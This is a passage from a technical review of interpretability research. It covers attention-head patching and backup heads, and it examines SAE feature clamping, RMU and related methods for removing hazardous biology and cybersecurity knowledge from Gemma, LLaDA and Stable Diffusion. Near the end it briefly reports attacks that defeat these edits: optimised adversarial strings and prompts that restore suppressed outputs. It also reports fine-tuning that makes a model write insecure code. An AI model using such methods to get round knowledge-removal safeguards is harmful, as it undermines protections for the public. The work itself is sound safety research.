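| Overwrite both | 2 | 3 | 3 | 7 |

The two accounts predict the same result for every experiment that overwrites only one head, whatever value the researcher writes in, because the extra term in $Y_2$ is zero whenever $a$ is at its normal value or B responds naturally to A. A researcher can distinguish the accounts only by overwriting both heads or by changing A while holding B fixed.

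The problem grows with the number of heads. A general cubic formula in two variables, one for each head, has 10 coefficients. When the connection is a straight line, as it is here, single-head experiments can determine only 7 combinations of those coefficients, which leaves 30% undetermined. With five heads, the formula has 56 coefficients, and 40 combinations of them, or 71%, remain undetermined.

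Connections in trained models aren't exactly linear, so single-head experiments provide weak evidence about the extra term instead of none. Kadu and colleagues compared overwriting one part with overwriting both in 185 runs on GPT-2 small and two Qwen models. In 171 of them, overwriting both made a term like the one above more than ten times as visible in mean square.

They then measured how much one head's effect changes when an earlier head does, using four of the heads that steer attention away from the repeated name, including L8H6, and the three name movers. For replacement values $u$ for the earlier head and $v$ for the name mover, with 0 standing for a head's normal output, they computed

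$$T(u,v) = \big[Y(u,v) - Y(u,0)\big] - \big[Y(0,v) - Y(0,0)\big]$$

The first bracket is the name mover's effect after the earlier head has changed, and the second is its effect before the change. In the median run, the two typically differed by only 2.62% of the name mover's usual effect. A repeat on 24 new prompts met both size limits set in advance.

Kadu and colleagues fixed the name mover's output in all four terms, so their result shows only that the later layers combine the two outputs almost additively. It doesn't cover the main way the earlier heads are thought to work, which is by changing what the name movers attend to and therefore what they write. The figure is also an average over many replacement values, and in the median run the largest single difference was 17.4% of the usual effect. The researchers couldn't establish whether the differences were larger than for heads with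 no known role in the task, because most of those were too close to the computer's rounding error.

The small figure is compatible with the large interactions that Vaidyanathan and colleagues found, because their experiments let every head they didn't overwrite respond. Ablating a feature to remove knowledge also lets the rest of the model respond.

### Small effects and large effects in removal claims

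If a model answers as before after a researcher overwrites a component, that is only weak evidence that the component doesn't normally help produce the answer. Head L9H6, for example, strongly promotes the right name when restored on its own, yet overwriting it improves the margin. McGrath and colleagues warn against treating a component as unimportant because ablating it has little effect, and suggest that more important components may be better protected against ablation.

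If replacing a component's output doesn't affect the model's recall of a fact, that refutes the claim that the model needs the component to recall it. A developer therefore can't remove the knowledge by removing that component alone.

A component can have a backup even if overwriting it has a large effect. On the task about years, overwriting the second MLP block alone lowered the margin by 0.517, even though the first block partly compensates for it. If self-repair restores 70% of a loss, the remaining 30% can still be a big drop. Spoofing may also outweigh the effect of a normally working backup.

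*Conditional Co-Ablation* proves that a fully dormant backup head and an irrelevant head can have identical activations, gradients and single-head ablation effects, so studying the intact model may not reveal the backup. It proposes ablating each head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the known components, and looking for heads whose effect has grown. This method ranked a random documented backup above a random other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing three other heads that did similar damage, instead of the known components, lowered the figure to about 40%, which is worse than chance.

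The search works only if the researcher already knows which components to remove first. Trying every set of three heads in GPT-2 small would take 487,344 ablations per prompt, and an SAE with 16,000 features has about 128 million pairs of features.

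## A biology feature in Gemma: zero changes nothing, a negative value flips the answer

In the experiment with the bat question, Farrell and colleagues wanted an inspectable method for removing knowledge. Retraining methods such as RMU can lower a model's score on hazardous questions, but it is hard to see what the retraining changed, and the knowledge may only be hidden. Switching off a few features with recognisable topics should make it clear what the model had lost. But setting the features to zero, the obvious way to switch them off, left the model's behaviour unchanged.

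They used two similarly named Gemma models, the first-generation gemma-2b-it and the second-generation gemma-2-2b-it. They asked gemma-2b-it the bat question. An important control gave opposite results in the two models.

### Questions the model gets right in every order

A researcher has to show that a model had some knowledge before showing that the model lost it. Farrell and colleagues therefore tested only the 172 questions that gemma-2b-it got right under all 24 orderings of the options.

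The filter rules out luck almost entirely, since someone guessing uniformly at random would pass it about four times in $10^{15}$ attempts. It also rules out a habit of choosing a particular letter. Each option appears in each position in 6 of the 24 orderings, so a model that always answers "A" gets exactly 6 right. The filter doesn't rule out a preference for certain wording, because the wording moves with the option. Gemma-2b-it tends to pick "All of the above" even when it is listed first, and that option is usually correct in this test.

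Some of the 172 questions are therefore a poor test of biology knowledge. Without seeing the question, the model got 72 of them right in at least 20 of the 24 orderings. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering hazardous text out of training data, found the same weakness in other models, three of which all answered 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly from the options alone. An edit that lowers the score on such questions may have changed how the model picks among the options rather than what it knows about biology.

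### Choosing features by their effect on the answer

Counting how often a feature fires on hazardous and ordinary text ignores what the feature does to the answer. Farrell and colleagues also tried a second method that starts from the answer. For each question, they took the raw score of the right option minus the average raw score of the three wrong ones. They then estimated how much each feature $i$ added to this margin:

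$$\text{attribution}_i = f_i \,\big(d_i \cdot \nabla_h\,\text{margin}\big)$$

The bracketed term is the rate at which the margin changes as the residual stream moves along the feature's direction $d_i$. Multiplying it by the activation $f_i$ gives a straight-line estimate of how far the margin would fall if the feature were set to zero.

They took the 20 features with the highest attribution for each question, clamped each one at −20, and checked whether the answer changed. They then dropped features that made the model lose more than a few correct answers on unrelated questions, along with the 3–5% that badly damaged its predictions on ordinary text.

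So the researchers shortlisted features by their estimated effect at zero, then made the final choice by their measured effect at −20. This process selects only features that work when clamped to a negative value. That is sensible for building a safeguard, but it makes the clamp's success weak evidence that these features hold the knowledge. The researchers also chose features on some questions and tested them on others, which guards against overfitting but not against this problem.

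### Feature 9163 on question 841

The most closely studied feature, number 9163, comes from layer 9 of gemma-2b-it's 18 layers. It activates on text about evolution, natural selection, mutation and adaptation. Its highest activation was 10.88 in 176,000 tokens of biology text from WMDP, and 2.6 in the same amount of ordinary web text.

Question 841 asks what it means that captive bats carry less antibiotic resistance than bats living close to people. The right option, A, is that human activity creates selective pressure, which makes bats more likely to carry resistant bacteria. The feature fires mainly on the words in that option.

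Farrell and colleagues clamped the feature at values from 0 down to −200 wherever it fired and recorded the probability of each option. They also measured the added loss on 50,000 tokens of web text, which shows how much the edit harms the model's general predictions.

| Clamp value | Answer to question 841 | Added loss on web text |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A, above 0.99 | None noticeable |
| 0 to −5 | Hardly changes | Very small |
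| −10 to −15 | A starts to fall and C rises to match | Very small |
| About −18 to −20 | C, above 0.99 | Very small |
| Beyond −20 | Roughly constant | Rises by orders of magnitude, but stays low |

A second check for side effects used 97 questions on US history, geography, computer science and human aging from MMLU, a broad exam for language models. Gemma-2b-it's score didn't drop at any clamp value down to −30. Losing even one correct answer would have lowered the score by about one percentage point.

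Clamping the feature to a fixed negative value changes the residual stream a lot even where the feature is weak, as on tokens that hardly involve the topic. If the feature's activation is 1, setting it to zero moves the stream by 1 unit, while clamping it to −20 moves it by 21.

A value of −20 is still modest for feature steering, at about 1.8 times the feature's maximum on biology text with the sign reversed. Templeton and colleagues typically tried values up to ten times a feature's maximum in either direction. They found that interesting changes in behaviour usually required values outside the range they had observed, and that values around a hundred times the maximum made the model produce nonsense. If this holds generally, we learn least about what the feature normally does from the values most likely to change an answer.

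### What a probability above 0.99 can hide

A probability close to 1 hardly responds to changes in the margin behind it, so "no noticeable change" at zero could hide a real one. Suppose that only options A and C are in play, that the feature is naturally at 10, and that A leads C by 15 plus the feature's value:

| Feature value | Lead of A over C | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (natural) | 25 | Above 0.9999 |
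| 0 | 15 | Above 0.9999 |
| −5 | 10 | Above 0.9999 |
| −10 | 5 | 0.993 |
| −15 | 0 | 0.500 |
| −20 | −5 | 0.007 |

These invented numbers give much the same curve as the real experiment. In the unedited model, the feature contributes 10 of the 25 points in the lead, so zeroing it removes 40% of the lead, but the probability doesn't visibly change.

The other possibility is that the later layers hardly respond to the feature between 10 and −5 and start to respond only below −5. The feature would then contribute almost nothing in normal use. Farrell and colleagues say that both A's raw score and its probability begin to fall when the clamp reaches −10 to −15, which seems to favour the flat response over the straight line. The most direct check would be to compare A's lead over C in the unedited model with its lead at zero.

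### A guess or a confident mistake

If the clamp had simply destroyed the knowledge, the model should guess. Farrell and colleagues reason that a perfectly unlearned model should get no more than 6 of the 24 orderings right. On question 841 the clamp changed the answer in 19 orderings, which leaves 5 correct. By that count the unlearning looks complete, but several quite different behaviours give low counts:

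| What the edited model does | Orderings right | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses evenly | About 6 | Low, near 0.25 for each option |
| Always picks the same letter | 6 | Can be high |
| Always picks the same wrong statement | 0 | Can be high |
| Still knows the answer and uses it | 24 | High |

In the original ordering, the clamped model gave option C a probability above 0.99, far from an even guess. Its lead for A fell by more than its original size, the same pattern as a portion eliminated above 100%. Deletion alone doesn't easily explain this, but spoofing does. The negative value probably inserted something that later layers treated as evidence against A or for C.

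Farrell and colleagues raise this problem themselves. They write that the edit might destroy the old information or replace it with new information. In the first case, the model should guess and give inconsistent answers across orderings. In the second, it should be consistently wrong. They say it isn't clear to them which is easier to achieve or more desirable.

The bat question doesn't fit either description neatly. If the edit had cleanly replaced one belief with another, the model would have answered no ordering correctly, but it still answered 5 correctly. Across other features and questions, the number of changed orderings ranged from 2 to 24. Where all 24 changed, the edited model's answers must have depended on something that moved with the options, such as a tendency to choose one wrong statement, because a model guessing evenly among the options would miss all 24 orderings only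 about once in a thousand questions.

A model can also be confident without the relevant knowledge. After RMU, gemma-2b-it answered "A" on 62% of questions, up from 25%, so a model that can't use its knowledge may fall back on a bias instead of spreading its probability evenly. A bias could also affect the answer to the bat question. Option A is the longest, at 19 words, and option C is next, at 17, so a model that favours long answers would choose C if something stopped it from choosing A. It would help to know how confident gemma-2b-it is on questions whose answers it never learned. If its confidence is usually above 0.99 on those as well, the clamped model's confidence means much less.

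The feature is active mainly on the words of the right option, so most of the edit falls on that option's text. The later layers may therefore reject A simply because the edit makes the activations on its text unusual, regardless of the model's knowledge of bats and bacteria. The feature should fire on the same words wherever the option appears, which could be why the clamp worked in so many orderings. Questions on which the feature fires mainly on a wrong option could test this explanation. Accuracy on them should stay the same or rise if the clamp only makes the model avoid the edited text, but fall if it removes knowledge of natural selection.

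### A random direction in place of the biology direction

The clamp uses the SAE's encoder to determine when to change the model's activations, and the feature's decoder direction to determine which way to change them. Farrell and colleagues worried that the direction might not matter, because once the encoder had detected a hazardous prompt, any large change to the activations would disrupt the model's answer.

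They had reason to suspect this because RMU seems to work in a similar way. It trains the model to move its activations on hazardous text towards one large random vector, fixed in advance. Arditi and Chughtai (2024) concluded in *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* that RMU mostly floods the residual stream with "junk" on such text. In the seven-billion-parameter Zephyr model, stopping the model from writing along the junk direction restored about 71% of the lost score on the biology questions.

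To test the clamp, Farrell and colleagues let the biology features decide when to act, but clamped a randomly chosen feature each time in place of the biology feature. In an earlier check on the bat prompt, they had clamped other features that happened to be active there. Together with the standard clamp, these experiments vary both where the push happens and what direction it takes:

| Where the push happens | Direction of the push | Result |
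|---|---|---|
| Where biology features fire | Their own | Lower biology scores in both models |
| Where biology features fire | A random feature's | Much weaker in gemma-2-2b-it, with more added loss; no weaker in gemma-2b-it |
| Where another active feature fires (bat prompt) | That feature's own | Sometimes no effect, sometimes a changed answer with large side effects |

In gemma-2-2b-it, a push of the same kind in another direction affected the biology answers less and everything else more, so the direction matters and general disruption can't be the whole explanation. This doesn't show that the clamp removes knowledge, because the effect would also depend on the direction if the clamp introduced a specific falsehood.

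The result in gemma-2b-it is much stronger evidence against the idea of removal. As described, the control clamps only the random feature, so the biology features would have kept their own activations. If the model fails with its biology signal still in place, the absence of that signal can't be the cause. The biology features would then serve as a detector, and their meaning would matter only for determining when to interfere.

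This would also explain why biology features have such small side effects compared with other features on the same prompt. Clamping a feature that rarely fires outside biology does little harm on other topics, whichever way the feature pushes the output. If the feature represents some common property of text, clamping it does wider damage because it fires on all kinds of text.

The bat question was tested on gemma-2b-it, the model in which the direction made no difference. But the random-direction control used a set of features and many questions, so it doesn't prove that a random push at the same tokens would also have changed the answer to question 841 from A to C. It is also unclear why the models differ. The researchers edited layer 9 in one and layer 3 in the other, used different SAEs, and chose the features by attribution in gemma-2b-it and by firing rate in gemma-2-2b-it. Any of these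 differences could be responsible.

#### What a push below zero might remove

Even where the direction matters, some of the clamp's effect could come from deleting information that belongs to other features, because the directions of related features often overlap. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (*Look Before You Steer*, 2026) point out that pushing the stream by $\alpha$ along one feature also shifts a neighbouring feature by roughly $\alpha c$, where $c$ is the cosine similarity of their directions (1 if they are identical, 0 if they are at right angles).

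If a neighbouring feature has a similarity of 0.3 to the main feature and an activation of 4, moving the main feature from 10 to 0 lowers the neighbour's activation by 3 and leaves it weakly active. Moving the main feature from 10 to −20 lowers the neighbour's activation by 9, enough to cancel it. The negative clamp might therefore remove a cluster of biology features that setting the main feature to zero only weakens.

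Khan and colleagues found some indirect support for this. They measured how hard they had to push individual features to raise a model's refusal rate by ten percentage points. Features with close neighbours tended to need smaller pushes, with a rank correlation of −0.55 in the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2. However, they measured refusals and used only positive pushes, so it is a conjecture that the same effect occurs with a negative biology clamp.

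A negative value may also have a meaning. Researchers often steer models with vectors computed by subtracting activations on one set of prompts from activations on a contrasting set. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) reports that such a vector can point meaningfully against a feature's direction, which an SAE can't represent because its activations are never negative. For some features, then, a negative value may represent something like the opposite of the topic, and the later layers would process it as content.

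### Several features at once, compared with RMU

One feature can affect only the questions on which it fires. To lower the score on the whole test, Farrell and colleagues clamped 10, 20 or 50 features together in layer 3 of gemma-2-2b-it and compared the results with RMU at various settings. Clamping 10 features worked best, adding less loss on web text than clamping 20 or 50 for a similar effect on biology.

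Clamping and RMU reached similar biology scores. The clamp did more damage to answers on unrelated MMLU questions, but seemed to add less loss on web text. The researchers judged the clamp's side effects to be similar to RMU's or larger, and thought that either the SAEs or the intervention method would have to change a great deal before this approach could succeed.

Khoriaty and colleagues repeated the comparison on gemma-2-2b, the version without instruction tuning. Their clamp set five features to −300, and acted only when a feature was slightly above zero, to avoid false alarms. The figures are percentages:

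| Model | Biology accuracy | Above-guessing accuracy kept | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 58.6 | 100 | 57.1 |
| RMU | 31.5 | 19 | 58.3 |
| Clamp | 29.9 | 14 | 55.2 |

The clamp lowered biology accuracy slightly more than RMU did, but it also led the model to answer about 14 fewer of the 725 MMLU questions correctly, while RMU caused no overall loss. The comparison may slightly favor the clamp, because Khoriaty and colleagues chose the clamp's features by contrasting hazardous with harmless biology but gave RMU only general Wikipedia text as an example of what to keep.

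Both edited models score close to the 25% expected from guessing, as a model with no knowledge should. But a model that always answers "A" would score about the same if the correct answers are spread evenly over the letters. A score near 25% is therefore consistent with deletion, a preference for one letter, or a mixture of misleading effects that average out. A score far below 25%, like the 0% in the athlete experiment, would have been stronger evidence of spoofing.

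A clamp that matches RMU also does not necessarily match real removal. If Arditi and Chughtai are right, much of RMU's success comes from a vector it inserts on hazardous text. The clamp also inserts a vector, but it uses an SAE to detect when to do so and leaves the weights unchanged.

### What could explain the lack of effect at zero

Farrell and colleagues conclude that zero ablation is ineffective and that negative values are necessary. The probabilities support this for feature 9163 on question 841. The evidence for the general claim is weaker, because the multi-feature comparison only clamped features at −1, −10, −50 and −100 and didn't test setting a whole set of biology features to zero.

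Even for the one feature, the result has several possible explanations. The simplest is that the feature is irrelevant to the answer. Question 841 already states that bats living near people have more resistance, which makes human activity an obvious candidate for the cause. The question's evolutionary language might activate feature 9163 without the model using that feature to choose A.

It is also possible that the feature matters but is only one of many that carry the same information. *SAEBench*, whose authors include Farrell, Lau and Conmy, notes that steering a few features can be enough to change a model's behaviour even when a concept is spread over many, but zeroing removes the concept's influence only if the researcher has found all of them. Finding them all is hard, partly because of feature absorption. For example, a feature for words beginning with S may fire on 95% of such words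 and miss the rest because more specific features fire on those instead.

Some of the information may not be in any SAE feature. When Farrell and colleagues replaced gemma-2-2b-it's activations with the SAE's reconstruction of them, the loss on web text rose by 0.89, so the SAE leaves out a good deal of information that the model uses, and zeroing features doesn't remove it.

If the set of features is incomplete, zeroing more of the related features together should eventually lower the margin. Some evidence suggests that edits of this kind can work without negative values. In *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026) shrank at least 50 features at a time towards zero, which harmed a model's predictions about the chosen fictional authors more than its predictions about others.

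A backup route to the answer is harder to rule out. Feature 9163 is halfway through gemma-2b-it, and the nine layers after it can draw on the question again from the other tokens and rebuild whatever the edit removed. Farrell and colleagues suggest a next step that would help here, which is to study how their interventions affect related features in later layers. If those features recover after the researcher zeroes 9163, the model is probably rebuilding the signal. If they stay low and the answer stays the same, the model has some way of answering that doesn't need them.

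The −20 result doesn't show which of these explanations is correct. A large enough negative value could change the answer whether the feature normally plays no part in producing it, is one of fifty features that contribute, or is the main contributor but can be replaced by others.

### The clamp as a safeguard

A company that only wants its model to stop giving hazardous answers doesn't need to settle any of this. On question 841, the clamp turned a correct answer into a wrong one with almost no measured side effects. Farrell and colleagues think the clamp could be useful when people can access a model only through a company's servers, although the knowledge stays in the weights.

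The clamp's effect depends on the layer. *SAEBench* scores SAEs by how much a negative clamp lowers biology accuracy without harming other subjects. SAEs at the latest layers tested, layer 19 in the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and layer 31 in the nine-billion-parameter one, scored close to zero. By that depth the model has probably already moved the information it needs to the last token, so editing the earlier tokens comes too late.

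The clamp's side effects may also be larger than measured, because biology was deliberately excluded from the MMLU questions. Feature 9163 responds to natural selection in general, not to weapons, so the clamp would presumably also activate when a student asks how evolution works. The student might then get a confident wrong answer with no sign of interference. A refusal would be a better safeguard than a false statement, but a clamp that flips the answer doesn't make the model refuse.

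*Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* reports that suppressing a single French feature in Gemma 3 stopped the model from writing French but not from understanding it.

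## Later attempts to remove knowledge by suppressing features

Farrell and colleagues' clamp acted on any token where a chosen feature fired, whatever the rest of the prompt was about. Several later studies tried to improve on it or test the idea behind it. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* and Khoriaty and colleagues kept the large negative values but changed what triggers them. Hatua and colleagues weakened features without making them negative. Kim, Jung and colleagues (*Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning*, 2026) used negative multipliers in an image generator. Seo and Kim (*Auditing Post-Training Unlearning in Diffusion Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026) changed a model's weights to suppress chosen directions. Enkhbayar (*Learning from Negative Examples*, 2025) compared holding features at zero at run time with doing so during training.

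| Study | Replacement value | What the edit changes | Main comparison | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* | −500 on every token of a flagged input | Activations | Other unlearning methods | Targeted knowledge removed, though traces may persist |
| Khoriaty and colleagues | −500 for one "refusal" feature | Activations | Clamping the biology features themselves | Harmful knowledge reduced |
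| Hatua and colleagues | 2% to 100% of the feature's own value | Activations | Text about other authors | Selective forgetting, but not certified deletion |
| Kim and colleagues | A negative multiple of the feature's own value | Activations | Other unlearning methods | Target no longer generated |
| Seo and Kim | No fixed value; training shrinks the stream along 64 directions per layer | Weights | Random features and random directions | Lower accuracy doesn't certify removal |
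| Enkhbayar | Zero | Activations, then weights | Amplifying the same features | Removing the habit requires changing the weights |

### Detecting a topic and suppressing it

The method in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, called dynamic SAE guardrails, starts with 20 features that are much more active on hazardous biology papers than on Wikipedia text. For an input $x$ of $T$ tokens, it computes the share of tokens on which at least one of these features fires:

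$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}[\text{some selected feature fires on token } t]$$

If this share is higher than in 95% of the Wikipedia texts, the method flags the input and sets all 20 features to −500 on every token. Otherwise it changes nothing.

The guardrails write the same value on every token of a flagged input, whereas Farrell and colleagues' clamp still shows which tokens involve the topic.

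The test used gemma-2-2b-it and the 522 biology questions that the model answered correctly in every ordering. The guardrails reduced accuracy from 100% to 29.64%, compared with 50.00% for RMU and 59.22% for Farrell and colleagues' clamp. With the guardrails, the model still answered 99.34% of a similarly filtered set of MMLU questions correctly.

These results reflect both a detector and an edit, whose effects need to be judged separately. A program that used the same flag and answered flagged questions at random would score about 25% on the hazardous questions it flagged and do no more harm on other subjects, even though the model behind it would know as much biology as before. The flag seems to keep the side effects small, because clamping without it at values beyond −100 also lowered the MMLU score.

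The paper justifies its choice of features with an argument about zero ablation, although its method never sets them to zero. If the output responds linearly to a feature, the effect of zeroing that feature is proportional to its squared activation, $f^2$, multiplied by a factor for the output's sensitivity to the feature. For a clamp at $-c$, the paper's appendix replaces $f^2$ with $(f+c)^2$. Suppose two features have equal sensitivity and activations of 10 and 2. Zeroing the first has 25 times the effect of zeroing the second, but when both are clamped at −500, the ratio is $510^2/502^2$, or about 1.03. At that strength, a feature's activation is still very useful for predicting which inputs will trigger the edit, but it is almost no help in predicting how large the edit's effect will be.

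Khoriaty and colleagues ran something close to the missing control. In one version of their method, when any of ten biology features fires, the edit leaves the biology features unchanged and sets a different feature, which an automatic labeller had linked to refusals, to −500. Accuracy on the biology questions fell to 27.2%, slightly lower than the 29.9% when they clamped biology features directly. MMLU accuracy was also lower, at 53.5% compared with 55.2%.

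Bringing the score close to guessing therefore didn't require suppressing the biology features. The edit is also odd, because if the label is right, a negative value should make the model less likely to refuse. A simpler explanation is that −500 is large enough to disrupt the answer whatever the feature represents. The edited model produced gibberish when Khoriaty and colleagues tried to force a hazardous answer from it with an optimised string of extra tokens. The comparison isn't exact, since the direct clamp set five features to −300, but it shows that a study can't attribute a drop in score to the suppressed features just because their firing triggered the edit.

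### Shrinking features without making them negative

Hatua and colleagues used the gentlest edit of the group. They fine-tuned four small models on TOFU, a set of questions and answers about fictional authors, so they knew that the models had learned the facts there and nowhere else. For each author, they ranked features by how much more active they were on that author than on the others. They then multiplied each of the top 50 to 500 features by a weight:

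$$f_i' = e^{-4 s_i} f_i$$

$s_i$ runs from 0 for the least specific feature in the selected group to 1 for the most specific. The most specific feature keeps about 2% of its activation and the least specific keeps all of it, so every replacement value lies between zero and the feature's original activation.

The harm to predictions about the target author doesn't contradict the null result from setting features to zero in Gemma. Hatua and colleagues suppressed many features at once and measured prediction error, which can detect a weakening too small to change any multiple-choice answer.

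The main measure was selectivity, the extra error on the target author divided by the extra error on the others. Selectivity rose with the size of the SAE in the larger models, but a ratio doesn't show how large the errors are. In a Llama model with one billion parameters, an SAE with about 4,000 features raised perplexity (a measure of prediction error) by 8.2 for the target and 3.0 for the other authors. With about 64,000 features, the increases were 132.7 and 23.8. Selectivity roughly doubled, from 2.7 to 5.6, while the extra error on the other authors grew about eightfold. Part of the difference between the SAEs may come from the larger one disturbing the model more.

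Comparing damage on the target author's text with damage on other authors' text can rule out equal damage to all text, which would give a ratio of about 1. It doesn't show that the features carry facts about the author. Suppose a feature's value is 10 on the target author's text and 2 on other text. Shrinking it to 2% of its value moves the stream by 9.8 units on the target author's text and by 1.96 on other text. If damage grew in proportion to the movement, the ratio would be 5 even if the feature's direction had nothing to do with the author. Moving the stream equally far on the same tokens, but in random directions, would test this.

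### Multipliers from −1 to −11 in image generation

Kim and colleagues worked with Stable Diffusion, which turns a text prompt into an image over many denoising steps. They trained SAEs to give different concepts more distinct features, so that removing "dogs in cartoon style" would do less harm to dogs in other styles or to other cartoons. To remove a concept, they replaced each selected feature's activation $f$ with

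$$f' = \gamma\,\mu f$$

where $\mu$ is the feature's average activation on images of the target and $\gamma$ is a negative multiplier. The edit applies only when $f$ exceeds the feature's average over all the calibration images, and it leaves the weights alone.

A multiplier of −1 therefore flips the activation's sign and scales it by the average. If the average is 0.5 and the current activation is 0.8, the replacement is −0.4. A multiplier of −11 gives −4.4. Unlike Farrell and colleagues' fixed value, the replacement is proportional to the original activation, so it preserves information about how strongly the feature fired.

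The table shows results for combinations of object and style, using the smallest sets of features tested. A classifier detected whether the target was absent, and whether the style or object still appeared in images that had only that one in common with the target.

| Multiplier | Target absent (%) | Shared style or object kept (%) |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 61.4 | 88.0 |
| −3 | 86.6 | 86.4 |
| −5 | 92.8 | 85.3 |
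| −7 | 94.4 | 84.6 |
| −9 | 95.6 | 84.0 |
| −11 | 96.8 | 83.5 |

Most of the gain comes between −1 and −5, and each further step lowers retention somewhat. But the sweep doesn't include zero, so we can't tell how much of the 61.4% comes from the feature's absence and how much from the negative value.

Suppressing some concepts may not require a strongly negative value. For each of the 50 styles, Kim and colleagues edited a single feature with a multiplier of −0.1, and the target style disappeared from 99.6% of images. If the average activations are around 1 or below, this edit is close to zero ablation. Painting styles may have fewer alternative routes through the model than a particular pairing of object and style does. However, a concept's absence from the images does not show that the model has lost the knowledge. An attack that optimises the prompt against the edited model reduced the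 share of images without the target object from 94.9% to 49.7%.

### Selected and random directions in a diffusion language model

Seo and Kim ran the most thorough controls. They studied LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a diffusion language model, which starts from a row of masked tokens and fills them in over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. At each of three layers, they picked the 64 SAE features whose squared activations were highest on cybersecurity texts relative to Wikipedia. They then trained small additions to the weights. On cybersecurity texts, the training aimed to reduce

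$$\lambda\,\lVert hQ \rVert^2$$

while penalising changes on other text. $Q$ spans the 64 decoder directions, so this term measures how far the stream $h$ extends along them, on either side of zero. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets how hard the training pulls the stream towards zero. The approach adapts *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (2025), and *CRISP* (2025) also trains a model to suppress selected features instead of clamping them at run time.

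These are the results at $\lambda = 0.2$, as percentages of questions answered correctly:

| Directions suppressed | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.03 | 64.61 |
| 64 random directions | 32.36 | 62.19 |
| 64 random SAE features | 30.23 | 61.69 |
| 64 selected SAE features | 26.82 | 60.34 |

In the last row, accuracy fell by 16.2 points, to nearly the guessing rate. Using random SAE features instead lowered it by 12.8 points, so about four-fifths of the effect didn't depend on choosing features related to cybersecurity. The extra training didn't cause the drop, because accuracy stayed at 43.08% when Seo and Kim left out only the suppression term.

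The remaining advantage depends on the setting:

| $\lambda$ | Selected: cyber / MMLU | Random directions: cyber / MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 38.00 / 63.25 | 38.10 / 63.96 |
| 0.05 | 34.17 / 62.74 | 36.64 / 63.36 |
| 0.1 | 33.77 / 62.08 | 35.38 / 62.71 |
| 0.2 | 26.82 / 60.34 | 32.36 / 62.19 |
| 0.4 | 25.36 / 54.10 | 25.87 / 58.22 |

The gap between selected and random directions on cybersecurity is 5.5 points at a setting of 0.2, but only 0.1 at the weakest setting and 0.5 at the strongest. The selected directions also reduce MMLU accuracy more at every setting. A fairer comparison pairs settings with the same side effects. For example, MMLU accuracy is 62.7% both for the selected directions at 0.05 and for the random ones at 0.1. In that comparison, the selected directions do better by 1.2 points, with a 95% interval that includes zero.

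The multiple-choice scores also don't show whether a model can still write an answer. When Seo and Kim let the models write their own answers to 100 cybersecurity questions at $\lambda = 0.2$, the model with selected directions suppressed returned nothing 91% of the time, and the one with random directions suppressed 90% of the time. The original model always wrote something. The multiple-choice test misses this collapse because it only compares the scores of the letters A to D. In the model with selected directions suppressed, the median combined probability of all four letters had fallen from 98% to 0.2%, so the test was ranking answers that the model would almost never write. On 24 of the 100 questions, this model ranked the correct letter first but wrote nothing when left to answer on its own.

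Selection may have helped so little partly because Seo and Kim chose features by one measure and suppressed them by another. They chose features by activation, which is never negative, but penalized the stream's full extent along the features' directions, whether positive or negative. If the stream lies 12 units on the negative side of a feature's direction, the activation can be 0 while the penalty counts all 12 units. In two of the three stages of text generation they measured, the selected features were more active on cybersecurity text, yet the stream extended further along their directions on the text the model was supposed to retain. The penalty applied only to cybersecurity text, but the same weights process all text, so weakening those directions could also disturb what the model was supposed to keep.

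### What a random control has to match

A random control should match the edit in everything except the choice of feature, and using the same replacement value doesn't ensure that. Suppose a researcher changes a biology feature from 10 to zero and sets a random feature to zero as a control. The random feature is probably at zero already, so the control changes nothing, and almost any biology feature would look important by comparison. A proper control would move the residual stream 10 units in a random direction on the same tokens. Clamping both features to −20 moves the biology feature 30 units and the inactive random one only 20, but at −500 they move 510 and 500 units, a negligible difference.

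The same problem arises when the edit is a training penalty. In Seo and Kim's model, the stream had larger components along the selected directions than along random ones, so at the same $\lambda$ the penalty pulled 1.2 to 1.3 times as hard on the selected directions. They raised $\lambda$ for the random directions to match and repeated the experiment with three training seeds, at a weak setting and with features chosen from text the model was generating. Cybersecurity accuracy was 41.2% with the selected directions and 40.5% with the matched random ones. MMLU accuracy was also 0.3 points lower with the random directions, so neither choice was clearly better.

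In a later run with a new SAE at a single layer and $\lambda = 0.1$, the selected directions lowered cybersecurity accuracy to 38.2%, while matched random directions left it almost unchanged at 42.6%. However, the share of the model's written answers in a valid format fell from 92% to 40% with the selected directions, and only to 88% with the random ones. This was one run, at a setting chosen after exploring several. It suggests that the choice of features can matter, but some of the effect may be on the model's ability to answer at all.

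In the first table, editing random SAE features did more damage than editing arbitrary directions, probably because the model uses the SAE directions. Testing both shows how much of an effect comes from editing any meaningful direction and how much comes from editing the chosen ones. Both tests need several random draws, since a single draw might happen to include an important feature.

A full sweep also shows whether a result depends on the value chosen. The selected directions had a clear advantage at $\lambda = 0.2$ but none at 0.025, so a researcher who tried only one of these values could have reached either conclusion. For a clamp, the sweep should run from the feature's natural value through zero to negative values, to show whether the decline starts within the natural range or only well below zero. The guardrail sweep ran from −10 to −500, so it can't show this.

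### Zero at run time and zero during training

Enkhbayar studied an unwanted behaviour, writing insecure code, rather than a body of facts. After fine-tuning on insecure code labelled "DO NOT USE", a small Llama model wrote insecure code in 76.7% of tests, up from 16.7%. Fine-tuning on the same kind of code without warnings gave 83.3%. Enkhbayar then looked for a mechanism in a different model, the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and identified four SAE features in layer 20 that were unusually active when it wrote such code.

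Holding the four features at zero while the model ran left the rate of insecure code at 88%. Multiplying them by 2 or by 5 made no significant difference either. But when Enkhbayar fine-tuned the model with the four features held at zero throughout, the rate fell to 0%, and the model's score on a general coding test dropped modestly.

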